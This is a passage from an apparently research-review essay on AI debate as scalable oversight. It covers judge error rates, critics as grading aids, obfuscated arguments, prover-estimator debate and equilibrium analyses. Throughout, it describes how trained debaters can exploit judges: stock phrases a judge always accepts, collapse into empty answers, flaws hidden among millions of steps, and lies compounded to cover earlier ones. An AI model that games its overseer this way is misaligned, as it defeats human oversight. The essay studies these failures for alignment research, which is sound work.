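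A trick that the model rarely produces may therefore go undiscovered for a long time, or forever. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers trained a model against the same AI judge ten times, changing only the random seed. In five of the runs the model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, which the judge accepted. The judge was no less accurate at the start of those five runs than at the start of the others.

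So the judge's average accuracy does not determine what debaters learn. A model can learn to give right answers from a judge who is right 70% of the time, and learn to use a stock phrase from one who is right 95% of the time. Testing the judge before training may reveal little about what debaters will learn, because their outputs change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite an AI judge that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

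In a debate, the debaters also influence which question the judge has to settle. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that a judge's error rate on ordinary questions may not carry over to the questions that debates between trained debaters end on. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions. If one debater can steer most debates to questions in that 1%, the judge will be wrong in most debates, even though the judge hasn't changed.

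### Three meanings of a consistent judge

It would be natural to ask for a more consistent judge, but this could mean any of the following:

- The judge gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same transcript.
- The judge favours the honest side in every branch of the argument. Whatever a liar says, the honest debater has a reply that leads to a win more than half the time.
- The judge's errors have nothing to do with anything a debater can choose.

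The two judges in the example differ on all three.

| | Judge who flips 30% of verdicts | Judge who always accepts one line |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on the same transcript | No | Yes |
| Honest side favoured in every branch | Yes | Not unless an opponent can defeat the line |
| Errors unrelated to debaters' choices | Yes | No |

The equilibrium argument needs the judge to favour the honest side in every branch. More exactly, there has to be an honest strategy *h* such that, for every lying strategy *l*,

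P(*h* beats *l*) > ½

This requires an honest debater to win against every lie, but only if it makes its best replies.

A judge doesn't have to give the same verdict every time it sees a transcript for honesty to win, and doing so isn't enough. A judge that flips 30% of its verdicts often contradicts itself, yet honesty still wins. The judge that accepts one line never contradicts itself, so a liar can rely on that line every time. Having several judges vote makes the verdict more repeatable, but it only removes the mistakes they don't share. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading AI judges made such similar errors that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

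UK AISI argues that debate designers can handle a judge's random errors by consulting the judge more often, but that systematic errors require asking the judge different questions that avoid the error.

If a judge were right more than half the time and its errors were unrelated to anything the debaters chose, honesty would beat every lie. But the equilibrium argument doesn't need such a strong assumption, and debate would have little purpose if it were true. The debaters' arguments couldn't change how often the judge was right, so it might as well decide without hearing them. Debate only helps judges whom the debaters can influence, so its advocates have to show that true arguments influence judges more than false ones do.

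### When an opponent exposes the trick

Advocates of debate can reply that the judge who accepted one line had no opponent to hear from. A critic is rewarded for defeating the proposer, so it has an incentive to explain that the line proves nothing. Irving and colleagues give this answer to the worry that an AI system might manipulate its judge, since the other debater can win by pointing out the attempt. They suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once an opponent has revealed it. They also observe that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in its reward, so the danger isn't unique to debate.

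Arcadia Alignment found some support for this reply without training any models. Its researchers generated many solutions to each problem and favoured those a weaker AI judge rated highest, which imitates some of the pressure of training. On programming problems, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Letting the judge read a critic's objections first removed this effect. On a set of abstract pattern puzzles, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so pressure to persuade doesn't always reduce accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 questions across three kinds of task.

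The reply has a limit, however, because the exposure must itself persuade the judge. Suppose that when a wrong answer contains the line, the critic's objection persuades the judge with probability *s*. The critic has to attack right answers too, and a false objection to one of them persuades the judge with probability *f*. The proposer's chances of winning are then

right answer: 1 − *f*

wrong answer with the line: 1 − *s*

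Right answers win more often than wrong ones only if true objections succeed more often than false ones (*s* > *f*). If true objections succeed 60% of the time and false ones 20%, right answers win 80% of their debates and wrong ones win 40%. If both kinds of objection succeed 60% of the time, right and wrong answers both win 40%. The critic has then made the line less useful without increasing the reward for being right. An opponent helps only if the judge can tell true objections from false ones often enough.

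An experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that it can be hard to train a model to persuade a judge of the truth. They trained a critic on a fixed set of solutions, using an answer key. When they rewarded it for saying whether each solution was right, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could evidently learn which solutions were wrong, but it struggled to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. They think that pointing out mistakes, or exploiting the judge's blind spots, is easier to learn than persuading it of the truth.

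The rules of a debate can also stop an honest debater from exposing a false claim. In the experiment with handwritten digits, debaters could reveal only pixels that were not black. Irving and colleagues think this is probably why false claims that a digit was an 8 succeeded so often, since an honest debater couldn't disprove them by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

Human judges may decide wrongly because of what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Irving and colleagues consider a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts. Refuting it may depend on a premise that the judge rejects, even though both debaters know it is true. They expect skilled debaters to learn to influence such biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify,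 and do harm otherwise.

UK AISI proposes letting the critic overrule the judge's answers, without having to persuade the judge, on a small share ε of questions chosen in advance. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, the proposer could then win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge were wrong about any ε of the questions. This protects against blind spots that nobody has located, as long as they are rare enough.

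A reader of the proposal commented that nobody can measure ε directly on questions without trusted answers. The reader added that if the critic sees the main question before choosing, it could use its whole allowance on the few judgements that matter to that question and defeat even an honest proposer. A reply suggested that judges with more expertise and resources could help estimate ε on some questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. That would base the allowance on how much capability they are willing to lose rather than on how often the judge is wrong.

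## The case that debate only makes the verdicts more accurate

On the third view, the critic is a grading aid. By pointing out mistakes, the critic makes the judge's verdict more accurate, and the proposer learns from that verdict as it would from an equally accurate one by a stronger judge or a panel of experts.

If debate only makes the verdicts more accurate, it is much easier to evaluate. A developer could collect some answers, measure how much a critic improves the judge's verdicts on them, and predict the value of debate training without doing any. The developer also wouldn't need a learning opponent wherever there was an easier way to get accurate verdicts.

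### Better supervision and better generalisation

The view fits a distinction that researchers already draw. In *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh describes "two orthogonal approaches to the same problem" of training a model whose work people struggle to grade. One approach improves the grading, for instance by having the model argue against another copy of itself. The other accepts weak grading and tries to make the model generalise well from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues study the second approach in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by having a weak model supervise a stronger one, as an analogy for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

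If the two approaches are fully separate, debate helps only by making the verdict more accurate before it reaches the proposer. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes a hybrid along these lines. People would judge a set of debates, and a powerful model would learn to extend their judgements to new debates. The debaters would not train directly on the original judgements.

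But the distinction doesn't establish that debate improves only the verdicts. Ansh recommends mixing the two approaches freely and comparing methods of either kind with each other. The two approaches are also hard to separate in debate training, because whatever the proposer learns changes the answers the judge grades next.

### What a critic adds for a weak judge

The best evidence for this view is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal measured how well weak judges graded stronger models' answers. They used 976 competitive programming problems, where a correct answer must pass hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the target grid exactly. The judge always saw the problem and the proposer's answer. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, so it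 didn't have to attack a correct one.

The judge graded answers in four formats:

- It saw the answer alone.
- In consultancy, the proposer also defended its answer and nobody replied.
- In an opening-only debate, the judge saw the answer and the critic's first statement.
- In a full debate, both debaters also made further speeches.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1, which they chose because plain accuracy flatters a judge who always gives the more common verdict. For right answers and wrong answers separately, they calculated

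F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 74% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

The table gives the changes in macro-F1 in points, where one point is 0.01.

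| Debater / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Critic's opening, compared with answer alone | Full debate, compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | −1.6 | +1.4 |
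| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | +2.3 | −0.2 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. The experiment found no effect for the other two, although it could have missed an effect of up to about 3 to 5 points. The first judge's gain over consultancy fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave that judge simpler instructions.

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In consultancy, the first three judges wrongly accepted an answer in 16.0%, 18.3% and 27.7% of all cases. In full debates, these figures fell to 8.7%, 8.3% and 18.5%, while wrongful rejections changed by less than two percentage points. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more valuable improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches bad reasoning while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. They probably understate the harm of wrongful rejections,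 since a training update makes a right answer less likely when its reward is below average.

### The critic has to know more than the judge

Debate helped only when the critic was more accurate at telling whether an answer was right than a judge who saw only the answer. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic scored slightly lower than the judge in one and only 0.7 points higher in the other. In the other three pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic after reading the critic's opening, whether or not the debate continued.

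Debate's success depended on whether the critic knew something that the judge didn't. Every debater in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairings where debate failed, so that advantage isn't enough.

The judge also had to check what the critic told it. One programming task was to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, and the proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can reach. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample cases from the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that the total for a tree with *n* nodes is at least 2*n* − 1, the judge worked through a three-node case of its own, found that the program's tree had too large a total, and rejected the program.

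The gpt-oss judge did much worse on another problem. The critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for zero and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts for signs that the judge had done its own checking. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking 78–100% of the time. No human reviewers tested how reliable these labels were, and with only five pairings, the researchers treat their account of when debate helps as a hypothesis.

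Speeches after the opening ones made little difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, full and opening-only debates led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit as a critic. When two consultants independently answered and defended their answers, the larger Qwen judge's score rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points compared with one consultant, and the smaller judge's fell by 5.6 points. The benefit of debate seems to come from an independent check on the answer.

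These results fit the view that the critic is a grading aid very well. In the successful pairings, a developer could have used the critic's opinion as the verdict and got labels of similar quality. But that would mean trusting a strong model to grade strong models, which debate is supposed to avoid.

Elasky and colleagues didn't train any debaters, and they warn that better labels don't guarantee that a model trained on them will improve or stay robust. They also leave open whether rebuttals that don't change verdicts could still help in training, for example by making the debates more varied.

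### What the view predicts

If debate matters only through the accuracy of its verdicts, a proposer's gains from debate training should track the improvement in those verdicts. Debate should help train proposers in the first three pairings and do very little in the other two. Rebuttals that leave the verdicts unchanged should add nothing.

A fixed critic should also do as well as one that keeps learning if the verdicts are equally accurate. Early evidence on fixed critics is mixed. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* is more encouraging than the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues.

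The view's most distinctive prediction is that a better judge could replace the critic altogether. In reruns on the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen debaters and changed only the judge or its instructions, which suggests a way to test this. The table shows the resulting macro-F1 scores.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
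| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

The stronger judge improved consultancy but hardly changed debate. With simpler instructions and no critic, it scored 0.820, close to the 0.833 that the weaker judge reached with debate and the original instructions. An experimenter could therefore train one proposer on verdicts from each of these very different setups, with the quality of the verdicts being similar.

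### Two runs with equally accurate verdicts

A direct test would have four steps:

1. Start two runs from the same model, with the same questions and the same number of updates to the proposer.
2. In one run, train the proposer in debates. Use an answer key to record how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.
3. In the other run, remove the critic and take the verdicts from another source with the same two acceptance rates.
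4. Compare the accuracy of the two proposers on new questions.

The other source of verdicts could be a stronger judge or the answer key with deliberate mistakes. Suppose the judge in the debate run accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Using the answer key, the experimenter can accept right and wrong answers at random with those same probabilities, so that each kind earns the same average reward in both runs. If the debate-trained proposer ends up less accurate than the other one, it may have found a pattern in its judge's mistakes, since the random mistakes have none. If it ends up more accurate, debate has taught it something that the two acceptance rates don't capture. For example, critics might find sloppy working easier to attack, so that a wrong answer reached by mostly sound steps earns more than a wild guess.

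Kenton and colleagues used the same judge with and without a critic, but the judge's accuracy changed differently in the two settings, so their comparison can't separate the effect of an opponent from the effect of more accurate verdicts. Their debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic. And because one model played both proposer and critic, practice at criticising might have made it better at solving problems. A clean test would use separate models for the two roles.

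The answer key has to be reliable too. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false acceptance rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues attribute the increase to flaws in the benchmark. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks, including tests that reject valid programs.

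"Equally accurate" is also hard to define. Matching overall accuracy is too loose a standard, because it ignores any pattern in the judge's mistakes. But if the two runs had to have identical transcripts and rewards, they would produce identical proposers, and comparing them would be uninformative. The view is substantive only under a standard between these extremes, such as requiring the two acceptance rates to match on easy and hard questions separately.

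A judge that always ranks right answers above wrong ones may still give a weak training signal. Suppose one judge gives right answers five votes out of eight and wrong answers four, while another gives right answers all eight votes and wrong answers none. If half of the attempts are right, the advantages (each attempt's share of the votes minus the average share) are ±0.0625 with the first judge and ±0.5 with the second, so the first judge's training signal is only an eighth as strong.

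Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general result of this kind. However accurate a source of rewards is, training is slow if it gives similar rewards to the outputs that the model is likely to produce. In their analysis, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(variance of the rewards)<sup>−1/3</sup>

A perfectly accurate source of verdicts can teach a model more slowly than a much less accurate one if its rewards are less spread out. In experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward sometimes worked better than training on the true one. A fair comparison between debate and another source of verdicts would therefore have to match the spread of the rewards as well as their accuracy.

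### Accuracy changes during training

The main objection to this view is that accuracy measured before training may not last. Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with Elasky and colleagues' on this point and argue that debate's main benefit emerges during training. They found that judge accuracy fell when a proposer trained alone but held up much longer in debate.

This makes the similar scores of 0.820 and 0.833 less informative than they look, because both come from testing answers by a model that has never trained against either judge. A developer might conclude that the stronger judge makes debate unnecessary, and then find that the proposer learns to exploit that judge within a few hundred updates. The critic could also learn to exploit the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, it gained nothing from a false objection, but a critic rewarded for defeating the proposer might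 become a less reliable guide.

The judge's starting accuracy may even matter less than how fast it declines. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge but let the proposer answer the critic, the judge's accuracy started lower than in their main debate runs but declined at a similar rate. The proposer ended up nearly as accurate as in those runs.

The two runs in the control therefore need equally accurate verdicts throughout training, measured on the answers that each proposer is currently writing. One way to do this is to add random errors to an answer key and adjust them at every step to match the debate judge's current acceptance rates. A stronger judge's accuracy would be harder to control, because it could fall as the proposer adapted to the judge. Replaying the verdicts from the debate run wouldn't work, because the second proposer would soon write different answers.

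A supporter of the view could accept all this and still claim that an opponent affects what the proposer learns only by keeping the verdicts accurate. But then measuring verdicts on a fixed set of answers would no longer be enough to predict the value of debate, and the critic might have to keep learning for the verdicts to stay accurate. Testing the claim would require training both proposers to the end.

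## Whether honest play is the equilibrium, and whether training reaches it

If a learning opponent does more than keep the verdicts accurate, the reason should lie in the debate game. The game can teach honesty only if honest play is an equilibrium for debaters with limited computing power and dishonest play is not. Training must then bring an ordinary language model to the honest equilibrium. The PSPACE theorem doesn't establish any of this for real debaters, because it assumes perfect players who can find the flaw in any argument, however long.

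### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They stopped several dishonest tactics by changing the rules. For example, when debaters dodged questions, the researchers made them state separate claims and argue about just one. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater knew was there but couldn't find.

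In the counting game described earlier, the critic always knew which half of the range to challenge. Prime numbers give a simple case where the honest debater doesn't know. Suppose the question is whether a huge number is prime, and it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know this one isn't prime. The liar claims it is, splits the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater would have to factor the number to know which range to challenge, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. It has to guess, the liar splits the chosen range again, and the debate almost always ends on a true statement by the liar.

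Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably convince a judge that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof that the quick test works. But they give a method that works for any false claim *F*.

The liar picks some statement *A* that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. It then argues that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true, so is *F*. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the liar's two claims is false, and nobody knows which because nobody knows whether *A* is true. The liar can defend each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*. This gives four steps:

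1. If *B*, then *A*.
2. If step 1 is true, then *A*.
3. If *C*, then (if *A* then *F*).
4. If step 3 is true, then (if *A* then *F*).

| The facts | The only false step |
|---|---|
| *A* is false, *B* is true | 1 |
| *A* is false, *B* is false | 2 |
| *A* is true, *C* is true | 3 |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | 4 |

Each additional round doubles the number of steps, but exactly one step is still false. After 20 rounds there are 1,048,576 steps, so an honest debater that chooses its path at random will reach the false one about once in a million debates. If the judge believes any argument that nobody has shown to be flawed, the dishonest debater wins nearly every time, so honest play is not an equilibrium.

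If the judge instead distrusted long arguments, it would distrust honest ones too, since they can be just as long. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than halfway already had around 30 claims. The debaters' widest disagreement on any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. A liar can also attack an honest argument by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

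Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument has to be either fairly small or so robust that only many mistakes could make it wrong. They worry that many important decisions can't be justified this way. It is less clear how often the problem would arise. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

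The honest debater's best response to an obfuscated argument is to say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge who simply picks the better estimate on each step would penalize this response. Suppose a step is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while its opponent claims 99.99%. The opponent's estimate will look better 98% of the time, so a debater trained to win as often as possible learns to overclaim. Barnes and Christiano therefore propose training debaters on a score that rewards accurate probabilities. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the true outcome, the honest debater averages about −0.10 and the overclaimer about −0.18, because the score heavily penalizes the overclaimer in the rare cases where the step is false.

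### Making honesty affordable

In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues include limits on computation in their definition of a successful debate. The honest debater must win more than half the time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, without doing much more work than it would take to solve the problem alone. The judge may ask for only a small number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

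They prove that such debates exist for any problem that a computer can solve in *T* steps, where some steps may call for human judgement. The debaters' work grows in proportion to

*T* log *T*

An argument with a million steps would therefore take them about 20 million steps of work, up to a constant factor. It would need no more human judgements than an argument with a thousand steps.

Competition between the debaters is essential. Well-known theorems show how a weak verifier can check one powerful prover's work on precisely defined mathematical problems, but they fail when the work depends on a black box, such as a person's opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make efficient checking possible again in such cases by having two provers compete.

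In exchange, the honest debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. In a debate about a computer program, it would have to document every part so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this version of an argument may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version that another AI could check is quite short. Debaters would then have to split the problem into smaller ones and explore only part of the long version, which would make obfuscation possible again.

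### Asking how likely each step is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates but change the critic's job. Instead of finding the false step, the critic says how likely each step is to be true, so they call it the estimator. Their debates work as follows:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
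2. The proposer splits its argument into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. The proposer chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The proposer splits that subclaim in turn, and so on until the debate reaches a claim that the judge can settle.

In each round the proposer receives

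stake × direction × (outcome − estimate)

and the estimator loses the same amount. The direction is +1 if the proposer said "too low" and −1 if it said "too high". In the last round, the outcome is the judge's ruling, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims, so the reward checks whether the estimator has been consistent from one round to the next.

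Suppose the proposer defends a false conclusion with ten steps, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each step a 90% chance of being true. If the proposer picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 when the step is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. With a stake of 1, its average reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also earns nothing on average. The estimator can say that the conclusion is certainly false, because it has reported that exactly one of the ten steps is false. It no longer has to find the flaw, but it has to know about as much as the proposer, because a proposer that knew which step was false could pick a different one and gain 0.1 every time.

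An honest proposer faces the opposite danger. If all ten steps are true, a dishonest estimator might call the conclusion false and give every step a 90% chance. This splits an error of 100 percentage points about the conclusion into ten errors of 10 points each. The proposer can expose one of these, but the penalty has to exceed what the estimator gained by denying the conclusion. The stakes therefore have to rise each round, by an amount that depends on how small the estimator can make each error.

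Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ, which they call the stability of the argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the subclaims' errors are correlated. When a conclusion needs all ten steps to be right, ρ is 10, because the errors may never coincide, in which case their probabilities add up.

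Overlapping evidence is more stable. In the paper's example, two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove that majority. In the worst case, exactly a quarter are always flawed but which ones varies, so each study has a 25% chance of being flawed and the conclusion is always wrong. The conclusion is then four times as likely to be wrong as each study is to be flawed, so ρ is 4. The paper compares this to code review, where a proposer can provide enough overlapping tests to support the claim that a program works even if the estimator gives each test a small chance of being wrong.

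The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ in each round. An error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ per round, so the proposer can always choose a subclaim where the estimator loses at least as much for the remaining error as before. Over *d* rounds of splitting, the estimator gains up to 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> by denying a true answer and loses ρ times that amount when the proposer exposes the denial. With three rounds and ρ = 4, it gains up to 1/256 and loses up to 1/64.

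### What the guarantee requires

The main result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the proposer leads and the estimator follows. Under the right conditions, in every approximate equilibrium of this kind the proposer answers correctly on more than

1 − 5ε

of questions, where ε is an error level chosen in advance. This is more useful than showing that one honest equilibrium exists, because it also rules out equilibria in which the proposer is often wrong. But it is a guarantee about the average question, and a clever lie may still win on some.

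The conditions are demanding. The proposer must be able to answer every subclaim its argument might lead to, and the argument must be ρ-stable. Each condition may fail on at most a share ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of questions. To guarantee more than 95% correct answers with three rounds and ρ = 4, each has to hold on about 99.996% of questions. The protocol may reject a true answer if every argument the proposer knows for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prefer this to accepting false answers, because the judge can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The protocol therefore suits noisy scientific evidence better than mathematical proofs, where a single mistake can ruin the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical subclaims instead.

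An earlier version of the paper used a different definition of stability, and its main theorem contained an error. Three of its authors found the error and fixed it in a version dated July 2026.

The honest estimator's work is also affordable only in a theoretical sense. It doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are, so the liar gains nothing by choosing impossible ones. But the bound in the proof contains the factors

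2<sup>3*q*</sup> / η²

where *q* is the number of subclaims per round and η is the error allowed in the rewards. With ten subclaims per round, three rounds, ρ = 4 and the 95% guarantee, these factors alone come to about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A real estimator might need far less, since this is only an upper bound, but nothing in the theorem says that an affordable one exists at this scale.

The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator. It builds one by starting with equal probabilities and repeatedly correcting any error that the proposer could detect. Detecting those errors requires the true answers to the subclaims, which would take exponential computation to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but leaves open whether ordinary training would find one.

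### When perfect debaters give wrong answers

Kovařík and Carey show that debates can go wrong even if debaters have unlimited computing power, in which case obfuscation wouldn't matter. In their model, debaters take turns revealing true facts, and each names a number between 0 and 1. The debater whose number is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The judge doesn't consider that debaters may have chosen the facts strategically.

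Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose the answer is 1 if ten separate conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. Each condition is equally likely to hold or not, and in this case all ten do. If each debater can reveal only five facts, the honest one can establish five of the conditions, while the liar reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then believes there is a 1 in 32 chance that the other five hold too, so the debater who answered 0 wins.

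Other questions can't be decided until every relevant fact is revealed. For example, the answer may depend on whether an odd or even number of conditions hold, with each condition equally likely to hold or not. If one condition is still unrevealed, the judge can only give each answer a probability of 50%. Both debaters then do best by answering ½, although the true answer is 0 or 1.

A liar can also stall by revealing facts that seem to refute the right answer until a second fact explains them away. The honest debater has to use a turn to answer each one, and the judge may run out of patience before hearing the evidence that matters. A more elaborate distraction could take up several turns.

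These are worst cases, which Kovařík and Carey chose to resemble the ways real debates fail. None of them requires a debater to state anything false. The honest answer loses because the judge can't hear enough of the facts, so a more capable honest debater wouldn't help unless it could make higher-level claims that summarise many facts. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to debate's success, but their model doesn't include them.

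### More than one equilibrium

Honest play can be an equilibrium without being the only one. In the two-strategy game, it was the only one whenever honesty beat lying more than half the time, but that reasoning fails when some lie only ties with honesty. This could happen if neither debater can find the flaw in an obfuscated argument and the judge tosses a coin.

| | Opponent is honest | Opponent obfuscates |
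|---|---|---|
| **Debater is honest** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Debater obfuscates** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Every pair of strategies in this table is an equilibrium, so neither honest debaters nor debaters that already obfuscate have a reason to switch. The result of training then depends on where the model started and on chance.

Kovařík and Carey give a more striking case. The question is again whether an odd or even number of conditions hold. All of them do, but the judge expects nearly all of them to fail. Each time a debater reveals another condition that holds, the judge becomes confident in the opposite answer, because it expects the rest to fail, so the last debater to speak decides what the judge believes. Every answer from 0 to 1 is then an equilibrium answer, including the true one.

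This suggests testing a debate by changing the order of the speakers. Kovařík and Carey warn that if the order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from leading to the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still produce a badly wrong answer. This can happen when each fact is an independent piece of evidence, a case in which they prove that there is only one equilibrium answer and that the order of speaking doesn't affect it.

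Suppose a claim starts with even odds. Ten facts each double the odds that it is true, and three facts each divide them by eight. With all the evidence, the odds are 1,024 to 512, a 67% chance that the claim is true. If each debater can reveal only three facts, the odds become 8 to 512, a chance of about 1.5%. This is the only equilibrium answer, and changing the order of the speakers would not expose the error.

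A game can also have an honest equilibrium and still reward lying at many points within a debate. Suppose the proposer has already made a false claim. If it admits this, it loses. If it invents more support for the claim, it has a 10% chance of winning. Because the game is zero-sum, it gets no reward for correcting the judge, so its best strategy is to keep lying, even though it would have done better to be honest from the start. Two perfectly honest debaters would never reach this position, but a model early in training would reach it often, and each successful cover-up would make the next one more likely.

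Different judging rules could encourage debaters to admit lies. Suppose a proposer who admitted a lie scored 0.2 and the opponent scored 0.8. The proposer would then do better by admitting the lie than by continuing, which scores 0.1 on average. Starting with a lie would still be worse than the 0.5 that an honest debater scores against an honest opponent. But the same rule would encourage a proposer to abandon a true claim whenever the chance of convincing the judge was below 20%.

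Cross-examination, another rule that Barnes and Christiano adopted, makes it harder for a liar to adjust its story. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved to, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning for its statement. But the rule's designers suspected that it creates a game with no equilibrium, because a debater has to coordinate with some copies of itself while staying unpredictable to another.

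### No reward for lying a little less

Even if honest play is the only equilibrium, it may be hard for training to reach. In some early debates between people, the rules told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so one exposed lie could settle the debate. This rule can be enough to make honest play an equilibrium, however the judge decides between two liars. But the researchers who wrote the rule recognised that the judge's decision in that case could matter a great deal to training, because debaters that lie half the time may gain nothing by lying a little less.

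Suppose each debater makes ten statements and is honest in each one with probability *p*. The judge prefers a completely honest debater to one that has lied 90% of the time, and otherwise tosses a coin. Against an opponent that is honest with probability *p*′, the debater's chance of winning is

0.5 + 0.4 × (*p*<sup>10</sup> − *p*′<sup>10</sup>)

Debaters have a strong incentive to become more honest only when they are already nearly honest. If both debaters start at 50% honesty, one that improves to 60% raises its chance of winning by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas if both start at 90%, one that becomes completely honest raises its chance by 26 points.

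A judge who ended the debate at the first exposed lie would give a better signal. If one debater lies in 40% of its statements and the other in 50%, and the debate continues whenever both or neither lie in a round, the more honest debater wins about 60% of the time. Improving from 50% to 60% honesty then raises a debater's win rate by 10 percentage points instead of 0.2. But this assumes that debaters can expose every lie and that the judge will punish even trivial ones. A debater caught in a small lie would have a strong incentive to argue that it was irrelevant.

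In prover-estimator debate, a proposer's maximum average reward against a good estimator rises with the proposer's accuracy, but the guaranteed gain is small. With three rounds and ρ = 4, the gain the theorem guarantees for being right always rather than 90% of the time is less than 0.0004 per debate, while the last round alone can be worth nearly 1 to either side.

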